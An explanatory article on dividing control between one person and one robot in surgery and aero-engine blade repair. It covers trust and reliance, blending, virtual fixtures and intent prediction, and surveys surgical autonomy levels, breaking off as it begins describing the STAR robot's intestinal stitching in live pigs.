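# Trust and the sharing of control between one person and one robot in surgery and engine repair

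## What does it mean for one person and one robot to share a job?

Surgeons and aircraft-engine technicians both use robots to work in places that are hard to reach by hand, such as a patient's abdomen or the inside of an engine still mounted on the wing. Some of these robots only copy the movements of the person at the controls. Others follow a path that software planned beforehand, while the person watches. Control allocation is the division of decisions and movements between the person and the robot at a given moment, and it can change several times during a job. Engineers have studied shared control for more than forty years. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces the early systems to settings such as space, where people could not easily go and robots could not yet work reliably alone.

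### A patient and an engine

With the da Vinci surgical robot, the surgeon sits at a console some way from the patient, watches a camera picture and moves a set of hand controls. At the operating table, robot arms hold instruments that pass through small cuts into the abdomen and follow the surgeon's hands. The da Vinci was the first robot that US regulators approved for this kind of keyhole surgery. Yip and Das (2017) point out in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* that it never moves by itself. Its computer does have one job of its own, which is to calculate how each joint of the arm must turn to put the instrument's tip where the surgeon wants it, and the surgeon never sees that calculation.

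Debris can dent the edge of a compressor blade, one of the many small blades that squeeze air on its way into the engine. Stress gathers at the dent, so a technician has to grind it into a smooth, shallow curve. In boreblending, the technician does this through an inspection hole, usually less than 10 mm wide, without taking the engine apart. Specialists normally travel to the aircraft and use long, thin hand tools. Alatorre, Nasser and colleagues, in *Teleoperated In-Situ Repair of an Aeroengine*, built a robot that lets the specialist do the repair without travelling. The technician looks at a three-dimensional picture of the dent, marks its deepest point and the two points where it meets the edge of the blade, and chooses the shape of the cut. Software turns these choices into a path. A second computer, next to the engine, then drives the grinding tool along the path and removes the metal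 in thin layers.

The technician steers the tool only in a loose sense. Over the internet link that the engineers tested, operators got feedback almost a second after each action, which is too late for anyone to guide a spinning grinder by eye.

### Three parties and four decisions

Each job has a person and a robot, and many also have a planning system, which is software that chooses the sequence of steps or the path the robot is to follow. The planning system often sits on the same computer as the robot's controls, but the two fail in different ways. The planning system may choose a bad path that the robot follows with perfect accuracy, or a slack cable may pull the robot off a good path. A surgeon who has watched an arm move precisely a hundred times has learned a great deal about the arm but very little about the software that picks its path. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning,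 and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats planning, the assignment of roles and the robot's own execution as separate layers.

The planning system plays little part in console surgery, because the surgeon keeps the plan in her head. It matters much more in a machine such as the CyberKnife, a robot that aims beams of radiation at tumours. Yip and Das describe how the surgeon outlines the regions of interest on a scan, a planning program computes how to deliver the dose, the surgeon adjusts the resulting plan, and the robot carries it out while the surgeon supervises.

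The person and the robot have four kinds of decision to divide between them: the goal, the plan, the movement, and when to stop. The division differs among the three machines described so far.

| Decision | Keyhole surgery (da Vinci) | Radiation treatment (CyberKnife) | Blade repair (boreblending robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Surgeon | Surgeon outlines the target on a scan | Technician picks the dent and the shape of the repair |
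| Plan | Surgeon, as the operation unfolds | Software computes it and the surgeon adjusts it | Software computes the path from the technician's marks |
| Movement | Surgeon's hands, which the robot copies | Robot | Robot |
| When to stop | Surgeon | Surgeon, who oversees the treatment | Technician, or the computer beside the engine if it detects a fault |

In the last row, a person may stop the work because it is finished or because something has gone wrong, and these decisions require different knowledge. In the engine repair, the robot takes a final measurement, and the technician then decides whether the repair is good enough. The on-site computer responds to some faults itself. An abnormally high load on the cables that bend the robot's tip suggests a collision, and an abnormally low one suggests a broken cable. In either case, or if the internet connection drops, the computer moves the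 tool back to a safe position and then informs the technician. The technician can also pause the grinding at any time and order a new measurement, since wind or a change of temperature may have shifted the blade.

Yip and Das give the usual reason for dividing decisions between a person and a robot, which is that people have judgement and can improvise but have shaky hands and get tired, while a robot is precise and tireless but has no judgement. That was a fair summary in 2017, but it barely covers planning software, which takes over some of the judging.

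### Teleoperation, shared control, traded control, delegation

In teleoperation, the person commands every movement of the robot from a console. The da Vinci is the standard example.

In shared control, the person and the robot both shape the movement at the same time, and designers have several formulas for combining their inputs. The Steady Hand robot, which engineers at Johns Hopkins University designed for work as fine as retinal surgery, lets the surgeon move the instrument but pushes back in proportion to the force at its tip. The final motion therefore combines the surgeon's intention with the robot's correction for tremor. The MAKO system for bone surgery shares control more crudely and perhaps more intuitively. The surgeon moves the cutting tool freely until it reaches a boundary stored in the software, where the arm resists.

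In traded control, the person and the robot take turns being in charge. For example, a surgeon might place a needle by hand, let the robot tie the knot, and then take the instruments back. Each transfer of control, in either direction, is a handover.

Delegation is a narrower form of traded control in which the person sets a task, gives the robot all or part of it, and keeps the right to take it back. The CyberKnife and the boreblending robot both work by delegation. In other forms of traded control, the machine may start or end a turn on its own signal.

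Researchers use the terms for sharing control loosely, so what a robot does is a safer guide than what its makers call it. Hagenow and colleagues date "shared control" to the early 1970s, when engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory wrote programs that inferred what an operator was trying to do and adjusted the commands accordingly. "Shared autonomy" appeared almost twenty years later, and many researchers now use the two terms interchangeably. An older term, "supervisory control", at first meant giving high-level commands to a lower-level automatic routine and later came to cover almost any remote operation. The "supervised autonomy" that Yip and Das describe is delegation.

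A level of autonomy is a step on a scale that runs from a robot that only copies a person's hand movements to one that plans and acts alone. Yip and Das use four steps (direct control, shared control, supervised autonomy and full autonomy), and in 2017 they knew of no fully autonomous surgical system. Surgery also has a numbered scale. These scales are useful, but a single step describes a robot only roughly. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, frame the design question better by asking which functions a machine should take over and how much of each it should automate. The CyberKnife automates much of the planning and movement, but the surgeon chooses the target.

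The level also does not indicate what a robot could do. Yip and Das see little technical reason for the surgeon to hold the MAKO's cutting tool. They attribute the arrangement more to the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process and to a judgement about how much of the operation a computer could safely take over.

### Trust and reliance

Once a robot does part of the work, the person has to judge how well it will perform. Trust is the person's expectation that the robot will do a given task well enough to rely on when something is at stake. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that researchers in this field still use as a starting point, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behavior of letting the robot act or accepting its advice, whatever the person claims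 to feel. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* counts even passivity as reliance, so an operator who neither corrects the machine nor takes over is relying on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as something that shows each time a person accepts or rejects its advice.

Trust and reliance usually go together, but a person can rely on a robot she doesn't much trust. Suppose a surgeon has delegated a row of stitches to a robot. She thinks it sets them too close to the edge of the tissue, and she would watch every one if nothing else needed her attention. Then a vessel starts to bleed a few centimetres away. For the two minutes she spends dealing with the bleeding, nobody watches the needle, so she relies on the robot completely.

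Daly (2002), in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, produced something close to this in the laboratory. Forty people, most of them US Air Force officers or officer cadets, directed aircraft in a simulated battle. They could give each order by hand, which took at least three mouse clicks and some positioning, or accept a computer's recommendation with a click. Daly told half of them that an attack on the computer had put its recommendations in doubt, and their trust fell. Of those who were warned, the ten with a light workload accepted 42% of the recommendations. The ten with roughly two and a half times the load accepted 62%, although they trusted the computer no more. Among those who were not warned, workload made almost no difference (82% and 84%).

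In that experiment, people who trusted the computer more did still use it more. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found no such link. In that study, 17 US Army aviators ran four flight-like tasks at once, with automatic help available for each. Neither their general readiness to trust machines nor their trust in this particular system predicted how long they left the help switched on. They were more likely to follow a prompt to use it when their workload was high, which agrees with Daly's result on workload. The results on trust may conflict less than they seem to, because Daly used a briefing to create differences in trust, while Ranes and colleagues relied on the differences already present among 17 people, and a group that small could easily hide a modest link.

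Neither study tested surgeons or engine technicians, and Daly's volunteers were beginners at their task. Factors other than workload can also separate trust from reliance. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, in part because they found it socially easier to approach. Lee and See mention the opposite case, in which operators trust an automatic system and mean to use it but don't, because they have no time to switch it on or find that the effort outweighs the benefit.

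Calibrated trust is high where the robot is dependable and low where it is not. Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, stress that designers should aim for calibrated trust, not simply more trust, and that the same robot may deserve different amounts of trust in different settings. In surgery, for example, bone keeps its shape, so a cutting plan from yesterday's scan still fits today, but soft tissue shifts. A surgeon with calibrated trust might therefore glance only occasionally at a robot milling bone but watch it constantly near an organ. People do not calibrate their trust automatically. The aviators used their automatic help about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable.

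Overtrust is relying on the robot where it fails, and undertrust is refusing to use it where it would have done well. Lee and See treat both as faulty attitudes and call the resulting behaviour misuse and disuse. In their example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a faulty navigation system uncorrected for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In their example of disuse, some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. The surgeon with the bleeding vessel is harder to classify, because if the needle goes astray, she has relied on the robot where it failed even though her opinion of it was sound. She needed fewer things to do, or a robot that stopped when she looked away, rather than more information about the robot's weaknesses.

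### Why study a pair?

She also needed somebody else to watch the needle. One person with one robot is a case of its own mainly because that person alone must watch the tool, notice errors and correct them, a cycle called the control loop. If that person misses an error, no colleague at a second set of controls will catch it.

*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) discusses search and rescue, where people may work alongside several robots. Team members there can learn how a robot is performing from each other's reports as well as from their own observation. If trust in a robot falls too low for a task, the team can reassign the task. A surgeon alone at a console relies mainly on her own eyes and training, and can reassign the task only to herself. But a larger team has its own problems, such as needing commanders and other outsiders to trust the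 robot too. Having more people also does not guarantee more vigilance, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* showed.

The person in a pair also has to monitor the robot while doing their own work, so a robot that takes over part of the work adds to the monitoring. In the aviators' experiment, task scores were about one point higher for every extra 10% of the time that automatic help was switched on, but the aviators did not rate their workload any lower. Ranes and colleagues suggest that they kept monitoring the automation even when it worked well. Other people monitor too little. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* describes two related lapses. In automation bias, a person accepts the machine's output as correct because that takes the least effort. In complacency, a person monitors the machine so little that the joint result suffers. Both tend to increase with workload, so people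 are likely to check the machine least carefully when the job is hardest.

There is also the practical reason that most experiments on trust in robots have used one person and one machine, partly no doubt because a change in behaviour is much easier to trace to its cause when there are only two parties.

In real operating rooms and hangars, more than one person works with the robot. During robotic surgery, assistants stand beside the patient to hold tissue back, apply staples, and suction and rinse the wound, working by hand and without the magnified view at the console. At the engine, a ground crew bolts the robot to the inspection port and talks to the distant technician throughout. FlightGlobal reported that regular technicians could do the fitting while a specialist elsewhere operated the robot. Any of these people might notice a problem and call out. An experiment with one person and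 one robot leaves out their warnings, so it may overstate how often an error would go unnoticed in practice.

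## By what methods can control be divided between a person and a robot?

Terms such as shared control and delegation describe who is in charge, but not how a robot combines two sources of commands into one movement of the tool. Engineers have five main methods for doing this. Each requires the robot's software to have different information about the job and tends to fail where that information is wrong.

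### Forbidden zones and guiding forces

A virtual fixture is a boundary or path that exists only in software but feels solid to the person through the controls. One kind keeps the tool out of a forbidden zone. The MAKO, for example, limits where the bone-cutting tool can go and leaves every movement within that limit to the surgeon. Another kind uses a guiding force to draw the tool towards a stored path.

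*Share control of surgery robot master manipulator guiding tool* (Fracczak, Szaniewski and Podsedkowski, 2019) describes a guiding force built for Robin Heart, a Polish robot for heart surgery. The software stores the path as a list of points. It repeatedly finds the point that best matches the tool's position and calculates a pull towards it that grows with the distance. It then removes any part of the pull that lies along the path, so the surgeon feels only a sideways nudge on the hand control. She sets the pace, and the instrument stops when her hand stops. She chooses the maximum force before the operation. In the tests the maximum was 7 N, roughly the weight of 700 grams, and someone who kept pulling away from the path felt no more than that.

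The main test was to trace an L and some small loops drawn on stiff paper, ten times each without help and then ten times with it. The guiding force cut the average time from 12.7 to 8.5 seconds for the L and from 19.3 to 14.1 seconds for the loops. For the L, deviation from the path also fell from 3.3 to 1.8 mm. The assisted runs came last, so practice may explain part of the gain. The test also used paper, which does not shift under the tool as tissue does.

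A virtual fixture works only if its coordinates match the patient's body. *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* states that keeping tools away from critical anatomy requires accurate alignment, and warns that errors of even a millimetre or so can damage nerves and blood vessels. A misplaced boundary resists the surgeon's movements in safe tissue and fails to resist them in the tissue it should protect. A gentle force makes this less serious because the surgeon can push through a wrong boundary, but it also lets her push through a correct one.

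### Division by direction of movement

Control can be divided by direction. A tool can slide in three directions and turn about three axes, and the person controls some of these six movements while the robot controls the rest. *Model-Augmented Haptic Telemanipulation* describes a simple case in which the robot keeps an object at a fixed angle while the operator moves it around. The remote robot can correct the angle more precisely and quickly than forces on the operator's hand control could, because its corrections don't have to cross the communication link.

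A surgeon placing a pedicle screw drills into a vertebra close to the spinal cord, so the drill must not move sideways. *Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human-Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement* (2024) describes a system in which the robot restrains sideways movement throughout, even when the surgeon alone is pushing the drill forward.

For this method, the robot needs the direction of the task, which in the drilling example is the line of the drill through the bone. If the patient shifts and the stored line is not updated, the robot will hold the drill firmly on the wrong course, and the surgeon, who controls only the depth, will push it further in.

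### Weighted blending

In weighted blending, both parties command the same movement at the same moment, and the robot carries out an average:

u = a·u_person + (1−a)·u_robot

Here u is the command that the robot carries out, such as a position to move to, and a is the person's weight, between 0 and 1. With a = 1 the robot only copies the person's hand, and with a = 0 it ignores the hand. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) describes this formula as a de facto standard, used especially widely in powered wheelchairs. It is also easy to set up, since the designer chooses only one number.

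In surgery, engineers have used blending for teaching. The trainee and the teacher each hold a set of controls, and the instrument goes to the weighted average of their two positions. Fracczak and colleagues think that weights fixed in advance are dangerous in a real operation. For example, an artery might tear while the surgeon and the robot have equal weight (a = 0.5). If the robot keeps its own target still, the surgeon has to move her hand 20 mm to move the instrument 10 mm, which she may not expect.

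There is a worse problem. Suppose a vessel 2 mm across lies directly ahead of the instrument. The surgeon steers to pass 3 mm to the left of its centre, while the robot's planned path passes 3 mm to the right. Counting left as negative, and with a = 0.5:

u = 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × (+3) = 0

The instrument runs straight into the vessel, although the surgeon and the robot each chose a safe path. Changing the weight a does not fully solve the problem. Even an instrument with no width would hit the vessel at any value of a between one third and two thirds. At a = 0.8, the instrument passes on the surgeon's side but only 1.8 mm from the vessel's centre, so the robot's input has brought her closer to it. At a = 0.2, it passes on the robot's side, overriding the surgeon's safe choice.

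Trautman proved a general version of this result. When the person or the robot has more than one plausible route, averaging one choice from each does not, in general, give the best combination of safety, efficiency and agreement between person and robot. He ran no experiments, but later simulations support his result. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) describes a program that searched for situations where a robot's assistance goes wrong. It found collisions even when the simulated person steered almost perfectly, because the person and the robot sometimes aimed for opposite sides of an obstacle.

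Blending is still common, and one remedy is to check the averaged command. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, measure the gap between the robot arm and the nearest obstacle and subtract a safety margin. Their software then limits how much the gap can shrink in the next step, with a tighter limit as the arm gets closer. Ten people used a simulated arm in virtual reality to put three cubes in a basket among obstacles. Blending without the check tended to cause more collisions than no blending. Adding the check reduced collisions, but there were fewest with the check and no blending. With only ten participants, these results are trends. Some participants preferred no assistance, and others preferred blending with the check.

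In the vessel example, this kind of check would keep the instrument off the vessel if the software had the vessel's location. It would not determine which side of the vessel the instrument should take.

### Predicting where the person is heading

The average fails in the vessel example because the robot chose its side regardless of the surgeon's choice. Intent prediction is meant to make the two commands agree before the software blends them. Hagenow and colleagues credit Dragan and colleagues with introducing a popular form of it. The software starts with a list of possible goals, such as several points where a needle might enter. It works out which goal best explains the person's movements so far, then plans its own movement towards that goal.

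For the vessel, the possible goals are "pass on the left" and "pass on the right". Once the surgeon's instrument drifts left, passing on the left becomes the more likely goal. The robot then replans to pass 3 mm to the left as well, so every value of a gives a safe path.

Trautman suggests that the robot should keep all its safe routes as options and score each one on its merit and on how well it agrees with the person. One way to score agreement is to multiply a route's merit by e^(−d²/2γ), where d is the distance between the robot's route and the person's, and γ sets how closely the robot must follow the person. The right-hand route is 6 mm from the surgeon's, so with γ = 4 mm² its score is divided by about 90. The robot would choose it only if its merit were about 90 times that of the left-hand route.

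Prediction is least certain at the start of a movement, when the person has given few clues. It also goes wrong when the person's real goal is not on the list. Suppose the list contains only "left" and "right", but the surgeon is pulling back to look at some bleeding. The software might calculate a likelihood of 0.02 for her movement if she meant to pass left, and 0.001 if she meant to pass right. Neither goal explains her movement well, but the software has to divide 100% between them, so it gives "left" 95% and the robot starts helping her pass left.

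*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) proposes a correction for this error. The robot estimates in absolute terms how well its best guess explains the person's movements, and a poor fit gives the person more weight. Even if the robot predicts the right goal, it may be bad at reaching it. *A General Arbitration Model for Robust Human-Robot Shared Control* (2020) therefore sets the robot's weight, 1−a, by multiplying confidence in the predicted goal by confidence in the robot's own performance, so a low value for either keeps the person in charge. If the two confidences are 0.9 and 0.5, the robot gets a weight of 0.45.

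### Letting the weight follow confidence

Trautman's analysis also gives a reason for changing the weight as conditions change. When there is only one good route, a blend really is the best answer, and the person's weight should be

a = σ² / (σ² + γ)

where σ² is the variance of the robot's estimate, a measure of how uncertain it is, and γ is the same constant as before. With γ = 4 mm² and a variance of 4 mm², the person's weight is 0.5. If blood covers the target and the variance rises to 16 mm², the weight rises to 0.8. This does nothing for the vessel example, where there are two good routes and the robot may be quite certain of the wrong one.

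The best-known surgical version of confidence-based shared control was developed for the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), a research robot for stitching soft tissue. *A Confidence-Based Shared Control Strategy for the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR)* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2019) tested it on cutting. The robot had to follow a pattern on samples of pig fat with an electric cutting tool while blood hid part of the pattern. The engineers first measured how accurately a person and the robot each followed the pattern alone. From these results they built a model of confidence for each, and a rule that allocated control according to the two. Compared with purely manual control, cutting accuracy improved by 6.4% and the operator's working time fell to 44%. The gain in accuracy is modest, so the main benefit was less work for the operator.

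Axel Krieger, who led the research, told Maryland Today that the method gives control to the human or the robot according to how well each could perform the next step. That sounds closer to a switch than a blend, with *a* moving between 0 and 1. *A Confidence-Based Supervised-Autonomous Control Strategy for Robotic Vaginal Cuff Closure* (Kam, Saeidi and colleagues, 2021) describes the group's later use of a confidence-based method to close the top of the vagina after the surgeon removes the uterus. By 2023 the group had developed an autonomous system for the same job, which *Autonomous System for Vaginal Cuff Closure* (Kam, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes.

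Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015) had earlier applied the idea to manufacturing in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, using it to fit a peg into a hole. The machine took more control when it was more certain, and the strength of the forces on the operator's hand changed with its share, so the operator could feel how certain it was. The task then tolerated errors more than five times as large. The signal to the hand matters because a person is left unsure how the tool will respond if the machine's share of control changes without notice.

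A weight can also depend on the person's attention. In the pedicle-screw system, it shifts as the surgeon looks towards or away from the surgery. The researchers counted any drill movement while the surgeon was distracted as a safety risk, and on that measure the shared method did better than either full robot or full human control.

### A test in two-handed suturing

Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing*, combined several of these methods on a research version of the da Vinci. Their system predicts the person's intent at two levels. At the higher level, a neural network identifies which part of a stitch the person is making. It classifies the last three seconds of movement from the two hand controls and two robot arms as one of four gestures or "other". At the lower level, the system uses the force on the controls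 to estimate where the person's hand is heading. It then blends that predicted position, rather than the hand's current one, with the robot's own target.

The gesture decides which directions the robot may influence. For the right-hand arm, the division is as follows.

| Gesture | Along the wound | Across the wound | Height above the tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positioning the needle | Person | Person | Blend |
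| Pushing it through | Blend | Person | Person |
| Pulling it out | Blend | Blend | Blend |
| Handing it back | Blend | Person | Blend |
| Anything else | Person | Person | Person |

For example, while the needle goes through, the robot discourages movement along the wound, which could tear the tissue. During the pull, it steadies the right hand so the person can concentrate on the left.

The robot's share in each blend depends on how reliably the camera has seen two sets of markers, one on the instrument and one on the practice tissue. The software keeps one tally of the moments when the camera saw at least one marker and another of the moments when it saw none, then divides the first by the sum of both. If each moment counted equally, seeing a marker in eight moments out of ten would give the robot a weight of 0.8. The weight measures only confidence in the camera, so it can be high even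 when the software has misidentified the gesture and is steering towards the wrong target.

Such mistakes were common. The network learned from ten recordings of one very experienced user and was right 81% of the time on held-out recordings from the same person. With the seven novices in the main study, it was right about 66% of the time.

Even so, the system helped. Seven novices, a medical student and a neurosurgeon, none of whom had used a surgical robot, trained for eight 20-minute sessions. Each then made four stitches in a silicone phantom, a physical model of tissue, both with and without assistance.

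| | Ordinary teleoperation | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Novices: total time | 892 s | 653 s |
| Medical student: total time | 859 s | 725 s |
| Neurosurgeon: total time | 1,162 s | 874 s |
| Novices: needle's angle error | 28.8° | 7.3° |
| Medical student: needle's angle error | 22.0° | 4.3° |
| Neurosurgeon: needle's angle error | 34.5° | 2.2° |

The angle error is how far the needle strayed from perpendicular as it went through the tissue. The novices also felt they performed better and needed less effort with assistance.

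The large improvement in angle may owe little to confidence or prediction, because in the assisted version the person could press a pedal to make the robot turn the needle to the correct angle. The study also compared the complete system only with ordinary teleoperation, so it cannot show how much a changing weight improves on a fixed one. In a separate test of reaching for an entry point, people took an average of 36 seconds with assistance and 62 without, but each group had only four people, and the robot's weight rose to 0.8 on a preset schedule. The conditions also favoured the robot, because participants worked from a flat picture with a 50-millisecond delay, which Hu and colleagues chose partly to emphasise how much less the person could sense than the robot.

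### Division by stage of the task

Division by stage, a form of traded control, is a simpler way to avoid bad averages because it assigns each part of the job wholly to the person or to the robot. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* notes that researchers increasingly describe surgical autonomy in terms of tasks and subtasks, since a robot may be quite independent in one and do nothing alone in the next.

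The dull stages of a task often suit the robot. In *Human-Robot Shared Control for Surgical Robot Based on Context-Aware Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2022), the robot can move instruments from one place to another by itself, because that needs little precision. The system blends the person's control with the robot's during transitions between stages, and it also has a manual mode.

The robot must recognise the current stage, and people do not always perform the stages in order. Fracczak and colleagues discuss a suturing system in which the surgeon pushes the needle through with one instrument and the robot then finds and grabs the tip with another. If the surgeon decides to withdraw the needle and correct the stitch, the robot may grab it anyway.

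Fixed stages can also waste the surgeon's time. Hagenow and colleagues point out that if a designer assigns suturing to the person because the robot occasionally needs help with it, the person must do all of it, including the many stitches the robot could have done. The alternative is to transfer control only when something triggers it, which requires a reliable trigger.

### The person chooses the goal and the robot carries it out

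The CyberKnife and the boreblending robot work this way, and so does ROBODOC, which prepares bone for a knee implant. Staff fix titanium pins in the patient's leg before a scan, and software uses the scan and the pins to plan the cuts. The surgeon checks the plan and supervises while the robot mills the bone. Yip and Das report that in clinical trials, the robot left a smoother surface than manual cutting did and followed the plan more closely.

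This method works well despite delays like the one in the boreblending tests, because a goal can arrive a second late without harm. Blending and guiding forces, by contrast, require continuous input from the person's hand.

In exchange, the robot needs far more information than under any other method: an accurate model of the target, a complete path, and a way to detect that the target has moved. The CyberKnife combines periodic X-ray images with markers on a close-fitting vest to follow a tumour as the patient breathes. If the tracking or the plan is wrong, the person can't feel the error because she isn't holding the tool, so she has to notice it on a screen and stop the robot. The robot may also precisely carry out a goal that was badly chosen.

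### What researchers use now

In a 2026 review, Hagenow and colleagues counted the methods in 195 papers on shared control that appeared in three leading robotics publications between 2020 and 2024. A paper could count under more than one method.

| Method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Optimization | 41 |
| Blending of inputs | 32 |
| Prediction of intent or goal | 22 |
| Virtual fixtures | 14 |
| Supervisory control, including choice of goals | 14 |
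| Traded control | 12 |
| Division by direction or by part of the robot | 10 |

In optimization, software repeatedly searches for the best movement under stated aims and limits, such as the one closest to the person's command that avoids obstacles. Its lead suggests that many designers now prefer to specify these aims and limits and let software work out the compromise, rather than choose a weight by hand. Blending remained in use, however, with seven papers in 2024 compared with four in 2020.

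Medical robots featured in 35 of the papers and industrial robots in only nine, so the counts reflect surgery much more than repair work. The evidence behind the counts is also thin, since 41 of the 195 papers had fewer than two participants and the median among studies with more than two was ten.

Large language models appeared in only three of the papers, all from 2024, so Hagenow and colleagues looked separately at generative AI, meaning models that learn from examples to produce new text, images or, in this case, robot movements. One of the three main uses they found is to simplify the controls. A model that has learned how a robot arm usually moves in a task can turn the two directions of a joystick into coordinated movements of all the arm's joints. Another is to let a person use language to set a task and, in some newer systems, to correct the robot while it works.

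The most important change for blending is in how the robot chooses its own movement. Some recent systems use diffusion models, which start with random noise and refine it step by step into a plausible movement. One of them, Diffusion for Shared Autonomy, treats the person's command as a rough version of a good movement and refines it in the same way. Another lets the person sketch a path or nudge the arm, and uses this input to favour some learned movements over others. These models can represent several distinct ways of doing a task. In the vessel example, such a model could in principle keep "left" and "right" as separate options and use the surgeon's movement to choose between them instead of averaging them.

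Hagenow and colleagues still consider generative robot control too brittle for safety-critical work. Words may also be too vague to specify a movement, and diffusion models can be slow to respond. There is also no dependable way yet to measure how uncertain such a model is, which a robot needs in order to give the person's input more weight, or ask for help, at the right time.

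## How much do surgical robots decide for themselves today?

Surgeons still make nearly every decision in a robotic operation. A few robots in hospitals carry out one narrow task by themselves after the surgeon has approved a plan. In laboratories, robots have chosen their own next step during part of an operation, but only on live animals and on organs from dead animals.

### The autonomy scale and the robots on it

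Researchers often grade a surgical robot's independence on a scale called Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) applied it to the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. They screened 37,981 database records and found 49 robots.

| Level | What the robot does | Example | Cleared robots |
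|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | da Vinci | 42 |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed movements for one task | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Produces a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | TSolution One, which mills bone for a new hip or knee | 3 |
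| 4. High autonomy | Carries out a whole procedure with very little supervision | None | 0 |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without a surgeon | None | 0 |

The count gives every model equal weight, however rarely hospitals use it. Level 1 robots make up 86% of the models and probably an even larger share of operations. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites company figures of about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures in 2025.

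Authors also grade the same machine differently. Lee and colleagues put the AquaBeam at Level 2, while Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025), in *At the cutting edge*, put it at Level 3. *Surgery 4.0* places robotic bone milling at Level 4, one step above the TSolution One's grade in the table. Some versions of the scale have a Level 0, for no autonomy, and *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems there.

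Much of the disagreement probably arises because, as with the CyberKnife, one number has to cover several functions. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes an international technical report that separates four of them: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. The AquaBeam executes the cut without the surgeon's hand on the tool, but the surgeon outlines the tissue to remove. An author who looks mainly at execution will grade it higher than one who looks at planning.

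Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because, in its view, the surgeon directly and continuously controls every system it has cleared. That description fits the da Vinci well but hardly fits the TSolution One, which mills the bone while the surgeon watches.

Lee and colleagues' count ends in December 2023, and the clearances announced since then do not clearly move any robot up the scale. THINK Surgical (2026) reported a clearance that lets surgeons use its TMINI, a Level 2 handheld tool for knee surgery, with another company's implant. LEM Surgical (2026) announced a second clearance for the Dynamis, a two-armed spine robot. The system tracks several vertebrae at once, and one arm can hold a vertebra steady while the other works on it. The company does not specify how much of that work the surgeon controls, so the Dynamis is hard to grade.

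### What robots do in hospitals

The surgeon still controls the camera and instruments of the da Vinci 5, Intuitive's latest console robot. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, reports that Intuitive announced European clearance in September for instruments with force feedback, which lets the surgeon feel pushing and pulling through the hand controls. This gives her better information without taking any decisions away from her. Intuitive also gives the new model more than 10,000 times the computing power of the earlier da Vinci Xi, which could eventually support software that recognises anatomy or warns her that an instrument is close to something fragile.

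The seven robots at Levels 2 and 3 each have a much smaller job. For the AquaBeam, the surgeon sets the angle and depth of the water jet and the contours of the tissue to remove, and the robot cannot cut outside those limits. The TSolution One works much like ROBODOC. Its software designs a plan around the patient's anatomy, and a surgeon supervises the milling. The iSR'obot Mona Lisa proposes where to take samples from the prostate, and the surgeon can change the proposal before the robot positions the needle guide and stopper. The ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles for transplants, tracking each follicle and adjusting when the patient moves.

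The other three robots are closer to assistants. The TMINI compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand as she follows a plan based on a scan. The Senhance can move its camera by following the surgeon's eyes. The CorPath GRX, which is used to control instruments inside blood vessels remotely, makes a few movements automatically.

Lee and colleagues note that all seven robots limit risk by having the surgeon review the automated actions or plans and decide which ones the robot carries out. This kind of delegation, approved in advance, suits jobs in which the surgeon can foresee almost everything that will happen before the task ends. Only two of the seven, the TSolution One and the TMINI, work on bone, although Khanna and colleagues say that most of the approved autonomous robots work on hard tissue. They also observe that these procedures need less complicated handling of tissue than keyhole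 surgery does, which fits the seven better because none of them has to pick up, stretch and sew a piece of bowel on its own.

The more autonomous robots were also more likely to have clinical test data. All three robots at Level 3 and three of the four at Level 2 had it, compared with only 13 of the 42 at Level 1. Very little of the robots' autonomy came from machine learning. Only two of the 49 robots had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions, and these features helped align the system to the patient, move the camera and take measurements.

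### STAR and the stitching of live intestine

Researchers have tried laboratory robots on the soft-tissue work that the cleared robots are not used for. In 2022 the team behind STAR, the stitching robot discussed earlier for its confidence-based sharing of control, reported using it to join intestine in live pigs. The join, called an anastomosis, is a ring of stitches that connects two open ends of bowel. Stitching it is difficult because the bowel is soft and shifts as the animal breathes.

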